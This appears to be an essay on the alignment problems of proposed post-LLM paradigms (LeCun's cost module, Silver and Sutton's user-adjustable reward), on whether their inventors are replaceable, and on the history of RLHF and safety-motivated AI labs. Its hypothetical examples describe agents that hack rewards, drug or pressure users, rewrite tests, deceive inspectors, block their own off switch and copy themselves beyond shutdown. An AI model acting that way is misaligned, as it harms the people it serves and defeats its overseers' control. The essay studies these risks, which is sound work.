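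The configurator steers the agent by changing the weight of each question, but no set of weights would rule out the drugged scene. It has the best possible rating on every question, so no other scene can beat it. To rule it out, the designers would have to add another term, such as whether the people had consented, and then train a network to recognise consent on video.

Byrnes expects failures of this general kind, though he does not claim that the robot would set off to buy heroin. It would have to think of the plan, and its critic would have to predict a low cost for a scene it had never experienced. Byrnes doesn't seek heroin himself, although his brain would reward him for taking it. But the frozen network can misjudge scenes unlike those the raters saw, and the critic can misjudge plans unlike those the robot has tried. Planning makes such errors more dangerous because the actor searches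 for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which may be one whose cost the critic has badly underestimated.

In another of Byrnes's examples, a robot gets good scores from watching films of happy people and starts editing its own films. It finds that certain strange textures on the screen raise the score far more than any real happiness does. Designers could penalise anything unfamiliar, and Byrnes sees some promise in that, but the obvious ways to do it would also stop the AI from learning and inventing.

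One reader pointed out that LeCun's cost module would probably work from the world model's representation of a scene rather than from raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make unfamiliar scenes easier to judge. But the raters would then have to label lists of numbers that partly reflect how the AI is thinking about the scene, and nobody may know how to read them. The world model also keeps learning, so the same numbers could come to mean something else, and the module's intrinsic cost could not adapt because LeCun made it permanent as a safeguard.

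Byrnes does not excuse LeCun for only sketching this module, even though most of the paper is a sketch. He compares the paper to a plan for creating a new intelligent species that leaves until later the question of whether the species will care about people. He argues that all other work on such a project should stop until someone has answered that question. Otherwise researchers may discover, and perhaps publish, a way to build powerful AI that is indifferent to people before anyone knows how to build AI that is friendly.

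He does think a solution probably exists, because something in the brain makes most people kind. He guesses that the brain's whole counterpart to the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code. He also guesses that an AGI would need only some of those lines, but nobody knows what they are.

### A reward that the user can adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose basing an agent's reward on measurements of the world, such as profit, exam results, energy use or a person's heart rate. They suggest that even one of these might produce broad intelligence, because a simple goal in a complicated world can require many skills. But people could not direct an agent that optimized only a single number, so Silver and Sutton add a way for users to adjust the reward.

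Their example is a user who asks the agent to "improve my fitness". A neural network turns the request into a reward based on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. In the simplest case, the reward would be w₁ × heart health + w₂ × hours of sleep + w₃ × steps, and the agent would try whatever raised the total. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and the training program would adjust the weights to match. If the user complained of exhaustion, sleep would count for more and steps for less. The agent would learn mostly from the measurements, and the user's feedback would keep the reward in line with what they wanted.

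This is better than a reward that nobody can change. In a podcast interview, Silver applied the idea to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips covers the world with them. He said a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change course long before that. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research.

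Byrnes (2025) argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the proposal would fail because of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. For example, an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners learned to collect points by spinning in circles instead of following the course. Similarly, a program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests can rewrite the tests so that they always pass.

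In the fitness example, the agent could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or drug the user to make them sleep longer. A more powerful agent might force the user to exercise and prevent them from cancelling the request. If the reward depends on the user's feedback, the agent can increase it by pressuring the user to give praise. The agent can also exploit the distress signals Silver proposes, by changing the people or the sensors so that less distress is recorded.

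Byrnes thinks adjusting the weights does not solve this if every possible mix of measurements rewards something dangerous. He imagines a system that combines 100 measurements and calls the result a "100-dimensional snake pit". He adds that he is reconstructing a vague description and may have it wrong. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal blog, also criticizes the description as vague because Silver and Sutton do not explain which signal should take priority when two conflict, or how the agent should revise what it learned earlier.

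The paint shaker is one of Byrnes's weaker examples, because a user would soon notice it and complain. One commenter objected that ordinary human feedback fixes that kind of cheating. However, feedback does not work if the agent can control it by deceiving or threatening the person who gives it. A simple coaching program cannot do that, but the agents Silver and Sutton describe would be superhuman planners, and their proposal includes nothing to stop them from doing so.

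### Wrong goals from the right reward

A reward function without loopholes could still leave an agent with the wrong goal. When an agent of this type compares plans, it usually uses its critic, which has learned from past rewards to estimate how good a plan will be. The estimate is close to the reward in familiar situations, but it may not be in new ones, and the agent then pursues something its designers never rewarded. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

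Byrnes's clearest examples come from people. An addictive drug would give a strong reward, but many people refuse to try it because they do not want to become addicts. Some alcoholics go further and change their future rewards by taking disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see an agent that had rejected it and then edited it.

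Such mistakes usually correct themselves in an agent that never stops learning, as Byrnes said in the discussion of his critique. The agent tries the plan and gets less reward than the critic predicted, and the critic adjusts. This correction comes too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as editing the reward function or sending copies of the agent to other computers. It also fails when the agent has learned to avoid a situation, because the agent then never finds out that it was wrong.

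### Training, inspecting and fixing

Developers cope with both problems today by trial and error. They train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for some time.

He argues that it stops working when an agent becomes good enough at real-world planning to plan around it. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings a packed lunch, an agent that expects its programmers to edit it under certain conditions will look for a plan that succeeds anyway. If its goal differs from theirs, the best plan may be to behave well whenever they are watching, and meanwhile to gather resources and copy itself to places where they cannot switch it off.

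Clumsy early attempts at this would warn the programmers. But they would probably continue the same debugging until the attempts disappeared, and then think they had fixed the problem. They could not tell from behaviour alone whether the training had removed the goal or taught the agent to hide it better.

For any of this to happen, an agent has to know that it has programmers, care about something that lasts beyond the inspection, and deceive well enough to avoid being caught. Programs that play Go or chess meet none of these conditions, so Silver's excellent record with them provides very little evidence about whether the same methods would work on a superlearner.

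Designers might prevent the problem by giving the agent only short-term goals. An agent that tries to improve someone's fitness over the next hour has little reason to spend months gathering power. Researchers at DeepMind have studied a related method, MONA, which is meant to prevent long-term strategies that people do not understand. Silver and Sutton count such strategies among the benefits of their approach. Byrnes finds MONA too limiting and reluctantly agrees with them that AGI probably needs long-term goals. If he is right, making agents safe this way would mean giving up much of the ability that makes the new paradigm attractive.

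### What the defenders can answer

LeCun does not think anyone has to solve alignment in advance. He wrote on Twitter that nobody "solved" the safety of turbojets, cars or rockets either, and that engineering for reliability is always a matter of continuous refinement. Aviation is a fair example, since aircraft became safe through testing, backup systems and crash investigations, without starting from a complete theory of safe flight.

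But a jet engine does not run more smoothly during an inspection, and after a crash airlines can ground every aircraft of the same type. LeCun's comparison therefore works for AI agents that cannot plan around inspection and for accidents that leave people able to respond. These conditions could hold for many generations of AI if takeoff is gradual, but if it is as sharp as Byrnes expects, engineers may get very little practice on the systems that matter.

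The guardrails in LeCun's design should work best where the designers can measure the danger directly. For example, a sensor can measure how hard a robot arm is pressing, and the planner can discard any plan that it predicts will exceed a limit. But no sensor measures whether the robot is deceiving someone, so a neural network would have to judge that. A planner searching for plans that score well could find ones that the network misjudges, as it could with the score for human joy. LeCun's paper mentions safety guardrails as terms in the planner's objective but does not specify them.

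Ivan Vendrov, who wrote a largely sympathetic summary of the architecture, thought its separate parts were an advantage because engineers could test them one at a time, as they can with the components of a self-driving car. They could also explain an action by looking up the low-cost future that the agent had predicted for it. Both benefits depend on each module keeping to its own job during training. Some readers worried that a world model might secretly start to plan, but Byrnes, himself a critic of LeCun's architecture, thinks this unlikely in such a design and believes that developers could guard against it.

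Vendrov thought that nobody could predict from the agent's simple drives whether its behaviour would be dangerous, so safety would depend mostly on the precautions its deployers took, with massive and continuing investment in testing. In the discussion that followed, one participant called the design "definitely dangerous by default" and expected developers to rely on simulated trials and on a supervising program that would switch the agent off if its plans looked suspicious. Both precautions depend on a dangerous plan looking dangerous to the supervisor.

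*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes a repair to H-JEPA, the layered version of LeCun's design in which the agent plans a whole day at one level and a single movement at another. The repair would add an "Altruism Controller" that records how much of a plan's appeal comes from concern for people and how much from power, resources or curiosity. Practical motives should dominate when a robot opens a kitchen cabinet to look for a knife, but concern for people should dominate when it plans its day among them. If the balance looks unusual or the situation is entirely new, the controller changes the agent's configuration or makes it think again at a higher level.

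The controller might catch the robot that schemes to recharge its battery. It would have more trouble with the plan to drug people, because all of that plan's appeal comes from the terms meant to represent concern for people. Only the check for new situations might stop it. The proposal also adds networks to the critic to judge plans by the standards of ethics, psychology, science and other disciplines. It acknowledges that the controller could fail, that the robot could tamper with it, and that people disagree about ethics. Byrnes replied that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinions counted.

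One commenter suggested that AI researchers might reasonably give another reply, that an AI's values may form before it is able to corrupt the feedback process. The AI starts out too weak to force anyone to praise it, and if it tries, it gets bad feedback. Byrnes responded that a capable learner keeps finding new ways to get its reward. A chess program learns early on that losing the queen is bad, but a strong one still discovers when to sacrifice it. People 100,000 years ago had no ice cream, video games or fentanyl, but their descendants found all three because they trigger the brain's reward system so well.

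Byrnes's own example of people who refuse addictive drugs gives the reply some support, because it shows that values formed earlier can withstand a stronger reward. But to rely on this, developers would have to know which values their agent had formed. The commenter was not optimistic about that either, and expected the agent to learn a complicated substitute for the intended goal, which would fail in strange ways when the agent encountered something really new.

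Companies may also have a commercial reason to deal with reward hacking, since an agent that cheats on its tasks is a poor product. Another commenter on Byrnes's critique suggested that developers might have to solve the problem before they could reach extreme capabilities, and so would develop the tools for alignment along with the capabilities. Byrnes agrees that companies can train away flagrant lying and cheating, because they can see it. Companies have much less commercial reason to look for cheating that nobody has noticed.

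In a talk, Sutton asked whether the threat from future AIs, which "don't even exist yet", is a property of the AIs or something people project onto them because they are unfamiliar. Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton's preprint makes confident predictions about what future agents will be able to do, based on how their algorithms work. One can reason in the same way about what those agents will aim for.

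### What language models take from human text

Byrnes thinks today's LLMs are easier to align because they learn by imitating people. As he explains in *Foom & Doom 2*, an LLM writes what it predicts a person would write, so it picks up people's habits along with their knowledge. People who act kindly usually have no plan to betray anyone, so if an LLM imitating them seems nice, Byrnes counts that as some evidence that it is.

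An agent that learns from reward does not come to care about people just by watching them. Suppose it sees a man queueing for ice cream. It learns that people who queue get ice cream, but this gives it a reason to join only if it already wants some. In the same way, it can learn everything about how people feel without caring about them. Most humans do care, because their brains reward them for fitting in and for the happiness of others. Designers of a new paradigm would have to write that reward themselves.

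Byrnes illustrates how much of LLMs' ability comes from imitation with figures he describes as a guess. Before training, a network might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of correctly answering a difficult proof problem. Learning to predict text might raise that to 0.1%, and all further training might raise it to 30%. On these numbers, imitation accounts for about 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten in the total improvement, and reinforcement learning only refines abilities the network already has.

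He expects this advantage to shrink. Training on human ratings removes openly bad behaviour, but it cannot separate sincere kindness from kindness that would end in betrayal, because the two look the same to raters. Training on tasks with checkable answers rewards success however it is achieved, and by 2025 experienced users had already reported that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. The more an LLM's abilities come from reinforcement learning, the more it resembles the agents that worry Byrnes, and the less of the advantage would be lost by replacing it.

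Silver's superlearner would deliberately do without this source of human habits. LeCun's agent would learn by predicting video, and an agent can predict what people will do without tending to act as they do. A sequel to the modified H-JEPA proposal would train the agent on LLM output, which might bring back some of those habits but would also bring back the dependence on human text that Silver wants to escape.

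### What the companies have published

AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab do not appear to have published anything in 2025 or 2026 that specifies or tests the safety of a general agent. AMI promises controllable systems but gives outsiders no intrinsic cost to examine. For Ineffable and Oak Lab, the most specific public account of safety seems to be the few paragraphs on reward that their founders wrote together in 2025.

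The companies could start testing before they have an AGI. They could train a small planning agent on feedback from a simulated user and give it the option of tampering with the feedback or blocking its own off switch, with some penalty for doing either. They could then improve the world model, let the agent plan further ahead, and count how often it took that option. If tampering became rarer as the predictions improved, that would support LeCun's argument that good prediction makes for safe behaviour, while an increase would support Byrnes's critique.

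## Would the new paradigm arrive later if these researchers stopped?

Whether LeCun, Silver and Sutton are hastening something dangerous depends on their replaceability, meaning the degree to which others would make the same discoveries at about the same time if they stopped. If AMI Labs closed and another group made the same discovery a month later than AMI Labs would have, the world would gain a month to prepare, compared with twenty years if nobody else had the idea for that long.

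### A simple model

Suppose n groups work independently and each has a chance λ of making the discovery in any given year. Together they have a chance of about nλ a year, so the expected wait is about 1/(nλ) years. Ten groups with a 1% chance each would take about ten years on average. If one of them stops, the expected wait rises to about 11.1 years. With a hundred groups at 0.1% each, the expected wait is again about ten years, but losing one group adds only about five weeks.

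These averages combine two outcomes. In nine cases out of ten, another group would have come first anyway, so stopping causes no delay. In the tenth, the group that stopped would have come first, and the paradigm arrives 11.1 years later on average, when one of the others invents it.

The delay from many groups stopping is also larger than the sum of the delays each would cause by stopping alone. If fifty of the hundred groups stopped, the expected wait would double to twenty years, though each could truthfully say that its own departure alone would add about five weeks.

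Some groups are more likely than others to invent the new paradigm. If a group with a share s of the total chance stops, the wait grows by s/(1 − s) times its original length. With a ten-year wait, a group with a quarter of the chance would add 3.3 years by stopping, and a group with half would add ten. LeCun and Sutton each did work that founded a field, so an equal share probably understates their influence.

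Groups also learn from one another. Suppose the other nine groups relied on the tenth group's published results and would work a tenth more slowly without them. If the tenth group stopped, the combined chance would fall to 8.1% a year and the expected wait would rise to 12.3 years. That is an increase of 2.3 years, about twice as much as in the simple model.

Money can lengthen or shorten the delay. A visible success attracts investors and imitators, who add new groups to the search. Stopping would prevent that. But when a company closes, its staff and investors may move to its rivals. If they all do, there is almost no delay.

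### How long would the wait be?

In this model the delay grows in proportion to the expected wait, so it depends on how soon a successor to LLMs is likely. Scott Alexander, who blogs about AI and forecasting, estimated this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more.

His figures follow from assuming that we are equally likely to be at any point in the interval between the last breakthrough and the next one. If the last breakthrough was T years ago, the next will come within t years if at least T/(T + t) of the interval has passed. The probability of that is 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(t + T). Setting this to one half gives a median wait of t = T, and setting it to one quarter gives a 25% chance of a breakthrough within T/3 years.

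The Transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, is nine years old (it dates from 2017), which gives a median wait of nine years for something equally revolutionary and a 25% chance that it comes within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median of sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. He concludes that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still take seriously the chance that it arrives in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

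The same formula gives a 25% chance that the wait exceeds 3T, which is 27 years for another advance like the Transformer and 48 years for one like deep learning. Anyone who uses the formula to argue that the danger may be near has to accept that it may also be decades away.

The answer depends heavily on which discoveries count. Alexander's list of landmarks includes neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a neural network with several layers) in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and models that reason at length in 2024. Counting from 2024, the median wait would be two years. From 1967 onwards, the gaps between landmarks shrink from 43 years to seven, five and two. Progress may be speeding up, or people may remember small discoveries only when they are recent.

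When applied to the past, the formula can be off by decades. In 1977, ten years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a median wait of ten years, but deep learning took another 33. In 2009 it would have given 42 years, but deep learning came the next year. Two misses do not refute a formula that gives only probabilities, but nobody can use a forecast this loose to decide whether to expect the next paradigm in 2029 or 2053.

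Alexander expects the next paradigm to come sooner than Lindy's law implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. He also observes that most fields gain researchers over time but still produce advances at a roughly constant rate. If so, each advance takes more people than the last, and as the field grows, the typical researcher contributes a smaller share and becomes easier to replace.

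His estimate is for a world in which LeCun and the others are at work. Estimating one group's effect on that date also requires an assumption about how much the group contributes. If the yearly chance is constant, a median wait of nine years corresponds to an average wait of 13, and removing one of ten equal groups adds about 1.4 years to that average.

### Cheaper computing and ideas already in print

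Computing gets cheaper whether or not any particular researcher stops. One commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that the computation of a human lifetime would cost about $200,000, and expected that to fall to about $30,000 within five years. A group with $1 million for experiments could then afford 33 such training runs instead of five, and more groups could afford to start. In the model, both n and λ would rise, so the remaining groups would make up for a missing one sooner.

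The commenter wrote that reasons such as cheap computing should not, on their own, raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%, though the progress of LLMs strengthened the case. If the chance is 25% and is spread evenly from year to year, the expected wait is about 35 years, and removing one of ten equal groups adds nearly four years. Someone who expects a long wait should therefore think each inventor matters more.

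Cheaper computing speeds up the search only if a lack of computing is holding researchers back. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AI would need a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4 in 2022. Many laboratories have been able to afford that for years, so his figures imply that researchers lack an idea. Falling prices matter more in Greenblatt's scenario, where an early, inefficient system might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime. At the commenter's prices, that would cost $200 million now and $30 million in five years, so many more companies could join the search.

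Large laboratories could also take over the work of a group that stopped. Alexander argues that they will not risk a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with size. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try out proposals they already have "lying around", after which progress will resume from where it left off. He also expects them to exploit a good idea quickly. Developers spent most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT building up computing power, and the data centres now exist.

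On this account, the influence of today's dissenters depends on whether LLMs keep improving. While they do, a few small companies do much of the serious work on alternatives, and the loss of one would matter. Once LLMs stall, the largest laboratories start working on alternatives too, and each small company's share of the work shrinks. But LeCun and Sutton have written several of the proposals that the laboratories would then try.

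The work of Gundlach and colleagues points to a weakness in Alexander's forecast of a quick recovery. They warn that limits on computing could delay the discovery of new algorithms as well as their use, because some of the best ideas look unimpressive in small experiments. If LLMs stalled because chips or electricity ran short, researchers would especially want a new paradigm, but the same shortage would make it hard to test one at full size.

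### If it works so well, why has nobody found it?

Some people argue that if a far better paradigm existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes associates this argument with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for expecting a gradual takeoff. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes mostly agrees with Christiano's broader view that researchers soon get close to the best efficiency they can achieve, but notes that this view may not apply to paradigm shifts, in which people start trying to do something different.

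Christiano's reply bears on whether other researchers would find the new paradigm, as well as when it would arrive. If researchers search efficiently, several groups will be close to any good idea, so one group stopping would make little difference. The failure to find a better paradigm so far would then be a reason to doubt that one exists. If researchers search inefficiently, a powerful idea can go undiscovered for decades, and whoever finds it may have brought it forward by that long.

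Byrnes has to believe something like the second account. He gives the example of causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework. The more AI resembles such cases, the stronger his complaint against the inventors, because a discovery that thousands of people have missed might not come soon without those inventors. But the resemblance also makes it harder to be confident that the discovery is only 5 to 25 years away.

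### Did LLMs delay their own successor?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, thinks the success of LLMs has already delayed AGI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, he said that OpenAI had "set back progress towards AGI by quite a few years", which he estimated at 5 to 10, because it had prompted the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research and because excitement about LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". In 2015 or 2016, he said, perhaps a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, but progress was faster because they explored more directions.

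Mike Knoop, who funds a prize for solving ARC and appeared on the same episode, supported the first point. He said the papers that introduced GPT-4 and Gemini contained no technical detail, although open publication had led to the Transformer. Chollet added that large laboratories had tried ARC and kept their poor results to themselves. When nobody reports a failure, other groups repeat it and learn less about where else to look.

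Chollet did not explain how he arrived at 5 to 10 years, and a delay that long could not already have happened when he spoke. ChatGPT had been out for 19 months, so even if every researcher outside LLMs had stopped work on the day of its release, the field would have lost only 19 months. Counting from 2020, when by Chollet's account labs still shared everything, the loss would have been about four years. Most of his figure must therefore be a forecast that LLMs would keep absorbing people and money for years.

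That forecast now looks too strong. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have together raised more than $2 billion for alternatives, so founders who leave LLM laboratories can evidently find backers. LLMs may have helped them, since investors who saw ChatGPT succeed are probably more willing to fund the next idea in AI. The new companies can also use chips and software that exist largely because of LLMs.

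The money has undone less of the other damage that Chollet described. Two very large investments in two designs do not bring back a field in which many people try different ideas, and they do not make the LLM laboratories publish again. A start-up with a billion dollars and competitors also has reasons to keep its work secret, so some of the new work may reach other researchers late or never.

There is also reason to doubt that LLMs led away from AGI. Chollet called them an "off-ramp" on the way to AGI and offered ARC as evidence that they had reached a plateau. LLMs have since passed the prize target of 85% on the original puzzles. Chollet could reply that models which reason at length have moved towards the mixture of neural networks and search that he recommended on the podcast. If so, some of the resources that went to LLMs contributed to the change of direction he wanted.

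### Simultaneous discovery

People have often made the same discovery independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and without Darwin there would still have been Wallace's 1858 essay. Isaac Newton worked out calculus in the mid-1660s and Gottfried Leibniz about ten years later. An example in AI is backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each weight in a neural network. Several researchers, including LeCun, derived forms of it independently between about 1970 and the mid-1980s.

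Such cases show that inventors are often replaceable, but "simultaneous" inventions can be years apart. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus ten years apart, which is a short time in the history of mathematics. But a ten-year delay would give people much more time to prepare for a dangerous technology.

Recorded cases of simultaneous discovery are also a biased sample. When two people make the same discovery at about the same time, they often dispute who was first, and historians hear of both. When one person publishes a discovery long before anyone else would have made it, nobody needs to make it again, so we never find out how long the next person would have taken. The Transformer is one such case. Researchers at Google published it in 2017, and other researchers adopted it.

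One reader of Byrnes's essay listed several later designs, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, that match the Transformer without much exceeding it. This suggests that the field did not depend on one group finding one particular design. But the inventors of the later designs already knew what level of performance was possible and had a Transformer to compare with, which made their search much easier.

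### Where progress in LLMs came from

Measurements of past progress show which kinds of researcher mattered. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design, at several small sizes and compared how much computation each needed to predict text equally accurately. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much as Transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend, they estimated that LSTMs would need 77 times as much at the amounts of computing in use in 2017 and about 350 times as much at those of 2023.

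They then estimated the total gain from all the algorithms they could account for between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the Transformer made up 72% of that gain. A correction to the rule for dividing computation between a bigger network and more text made up most of the rest. The many smaller refinements they included together gave a gain of only 2.6 times. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has consisted of long periods of refinement, interrupted by rare changes of architecture.

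These figures suggest that most people who improve LLMs are easy to replace, since each contributes a small part of a small factor, but that a few inventors could matter a great deal. This fits Byrnes's decision to single out people looking for new paradigms, although the figures cover architecture changes within LLMs, which are smaller than the change he has in mind.

The exact percentages are uncertain because none of the networks compared had more than about 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to training runs many thousands of times larger. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues left out better training data, which researchers often count as algorithmic progress, as Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* explains. Companies can buy much of that improvement by paying experts to write and check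 material, so it depends even less on particular inventors.

An important discovery may be one that others were about to make. Forethought argues that the Transformer could not have stayed undiscovered for long because its advantage grows with computing power. In 2026, even a very bad version might be 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and anyone who tried it would notice. As computing power grows, researchers need less judgement to recognise such an idea, and several groups become able to do so at about the same time.

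The corrected rule for dividing computation is a real example of this. The original rule appeared in 2020 and the correction in 2022. Byrnes thinks the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and that researchers found it fairly soon after that. Finding it also took a series of expensive runs that few could have paid for earlier.

The case also shows how the simple model can mislead. If most laboratories took their rule from the same influential paper, they were not searching independently, and ten laboratories could all miss what one of them might have found by testing the rule itself. Gundlach and colleagues caution that for many models it is unclear which rule the developers used. When groups copy one another's assumptions, there are fewer independent searches than laboratories, and a researcher who doesn't copy them is harder to replace.

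Followers do catch up fast once a leader has shown what is possible. MIRI's study of catch-up progress predicts that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability will fall by a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 200. One reader objected that the study's results came mainly from a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models could then match them with less computation, without any unusual progress.

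Even if the figure is right, it measures how fast others follow a discovery, not how long they would take to make it on their own. DeepSeek built an efficient model despite American export controls on advanced chips, but the methods Epoch AI lists for DeepSeek include a mixture-of-experts design, which others had developed earlier. When others can follow quickly, the first demonstration matters more, because every competitor learns from it that the approach works.

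Forethought's argument applies less well to the paradigm Byrnes fears. If an idea becomes apparent as computers grow more powerful, many groups will find it at once. But computers have been powerful enough for years to run a learning algorithm that works on ten chips, and nobody has found one. Either the algorithm does not exist in the form he imagines, or finding it takes an unusual insight. If it takes an unusual insight, whoever has it may be many years ahead of everyone else.

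Much of what others would need to continue the current companies' work is already public. LeCun published his architecture in 2022, and Silver and Sutton described their programme in 2025. Those papers would remain available if AMI Labs closed. AMI Labs now mostly adds money, engineering and whatever it learns about making the design work. A rival with similar funding could supply most of that, but few have it. If AMI Labs accounts for a tenth of the total chance of inventing the new paradigm, and the expected wait is ten years, closing it would delay the paradigm by about a year on average. If only one researcher understood how the cortex learns, that researcher could delay it far longer by not publishing.

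## Has research done in the name of safety sped up AI before?

People who worried about AI's risks developed much of the training method behind ChatGPT, and they founded or funded three of the leading laboratories. Whether these efforts did more harm than good depends on how soon others would have done the same things and how much they improved safety. This history is the closest precedent for trying to make AI safer by inventing a new paradigm.

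### Training on human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people comparing pairs of answers from a model. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score r. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), which is 88% if A scores 2 points more than B. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so a limited number of human comparisons can guide many training steps.

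Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and regarded it as a first step in alignment. The method trains an AI on people's judgements of what it does, because nobody can write down everything people want as a formula. Most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on such expensive data was impractical. He wanted to show that it worked and then move on to harder problems, such as how people could judge work they do not fully understand. A 2017 language-model prototype was unpromising, and a larger team finished its first language-model project in 2019. Colleagues later applied the method to OpenAI's products.

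ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Soon afterwards, Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) and argued that RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' profits. In a footnote added much later, partly in response to readers' comments, he made a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

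One of those readers had disputed the claim about profits, arguing that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion in investment. Christiano replied that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT amazed people because it was free and easy to use, and because few of them had noticed how far the models had already come. In his view, the release of GPT-4 would have shown them this a few months later anyway.

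Their estimates of the effect were closer than this suggests. The reader put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano estimated that OpenAI could have delayed AGI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT, and the reader said eight to sixteen. The reader credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which makes RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. These are guesses made in an argument, and Christiano was judging his own career.

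Two OpenAI models offer some evidence of how much RLHF helps. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people had rated highly, without reinforcement learning, and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement, though OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time. The reader pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was apparently trained without RLHF and behaved so erratically that the reader called it commercially unviable. Others in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

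Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently matters even if others would eventually have done it, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefit. He was confident that others would have adopted RLHF once it became profitable. If so, the harm was small, but the benefit was also limited, because safety researchers only got RLHF some years earlier than they otherwise would have.

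During those years, RLHF gave safety researchers models in which they could study reward hacking and other failures that had previously been hypothetical. The harder methods they hoped to develop also use the same components as RLHF. But Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up work did not succeed on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge, to give interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Researchers would therefore have lost little by waiting for the larger models.

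He also argued that holding RLHF back would have been risky, because people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt once they realized what it could do. A reader asked whether it would be better to hold back and then decide together not to rush. It would, but in 2023 nobody had a way to make that decision together.

### Laboratories founded out of concern about AI

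Christiano thought a better argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped to train large language models in the first place. This argument is about the organisations that used a technique rather than the technique itself.

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) blames the people who warned about AI for launching the companies they now fear. By his account, DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference on the subject, months before they co-founded OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic and gave alignment as their reason. From 2015,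 the laboratories also recruited at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to do good.

Landau-Taylor says that people foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the campaign to raise awareness of AI risk, including the head of MIRI, whether they might inspire the research they opposed. Both agreed they might, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders describes the temptation he felt at OpenAI, where he sometimes imagined himself as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. He thinks many people drawn to effective altruism would have joined the effort to build the atomic bomb too, as clever but naive technologists worried about a dangerous invention.

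A race can do harm even if every competitor cares about safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use and study AI systems at each level of ability before better ones replace them. Competition also draws people away from safety research.

It is much harder to say what would have happened without these laboratories. Google had the money, the chips and the Transformer, which its researchers invented for reasons unrelated to alignment. But it had decided not to build very large language models aggressively, so OpenAI probably brought chatbots forward by more than RLHF alone did, though nobody seems to have estimated by how much. It is also uncertain whether OpenAI sped up AGI overall. Chollet claims that it delayed AGI by drawing the whole field into LLMs, which would mean that its safety-minded founders sped up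 the wrong paradigm.

Landau-Taylor himself doubts that a delay would help. He thinks American institutions are getting worse at handling hard problems, so a later AGI might arrive under a less competent government. This is a fair objection to a delay meant only to give politicians time to prepare. It is a weaker objection to a delay meant for technical research, because alignment results accumulate whether or not governments improve.

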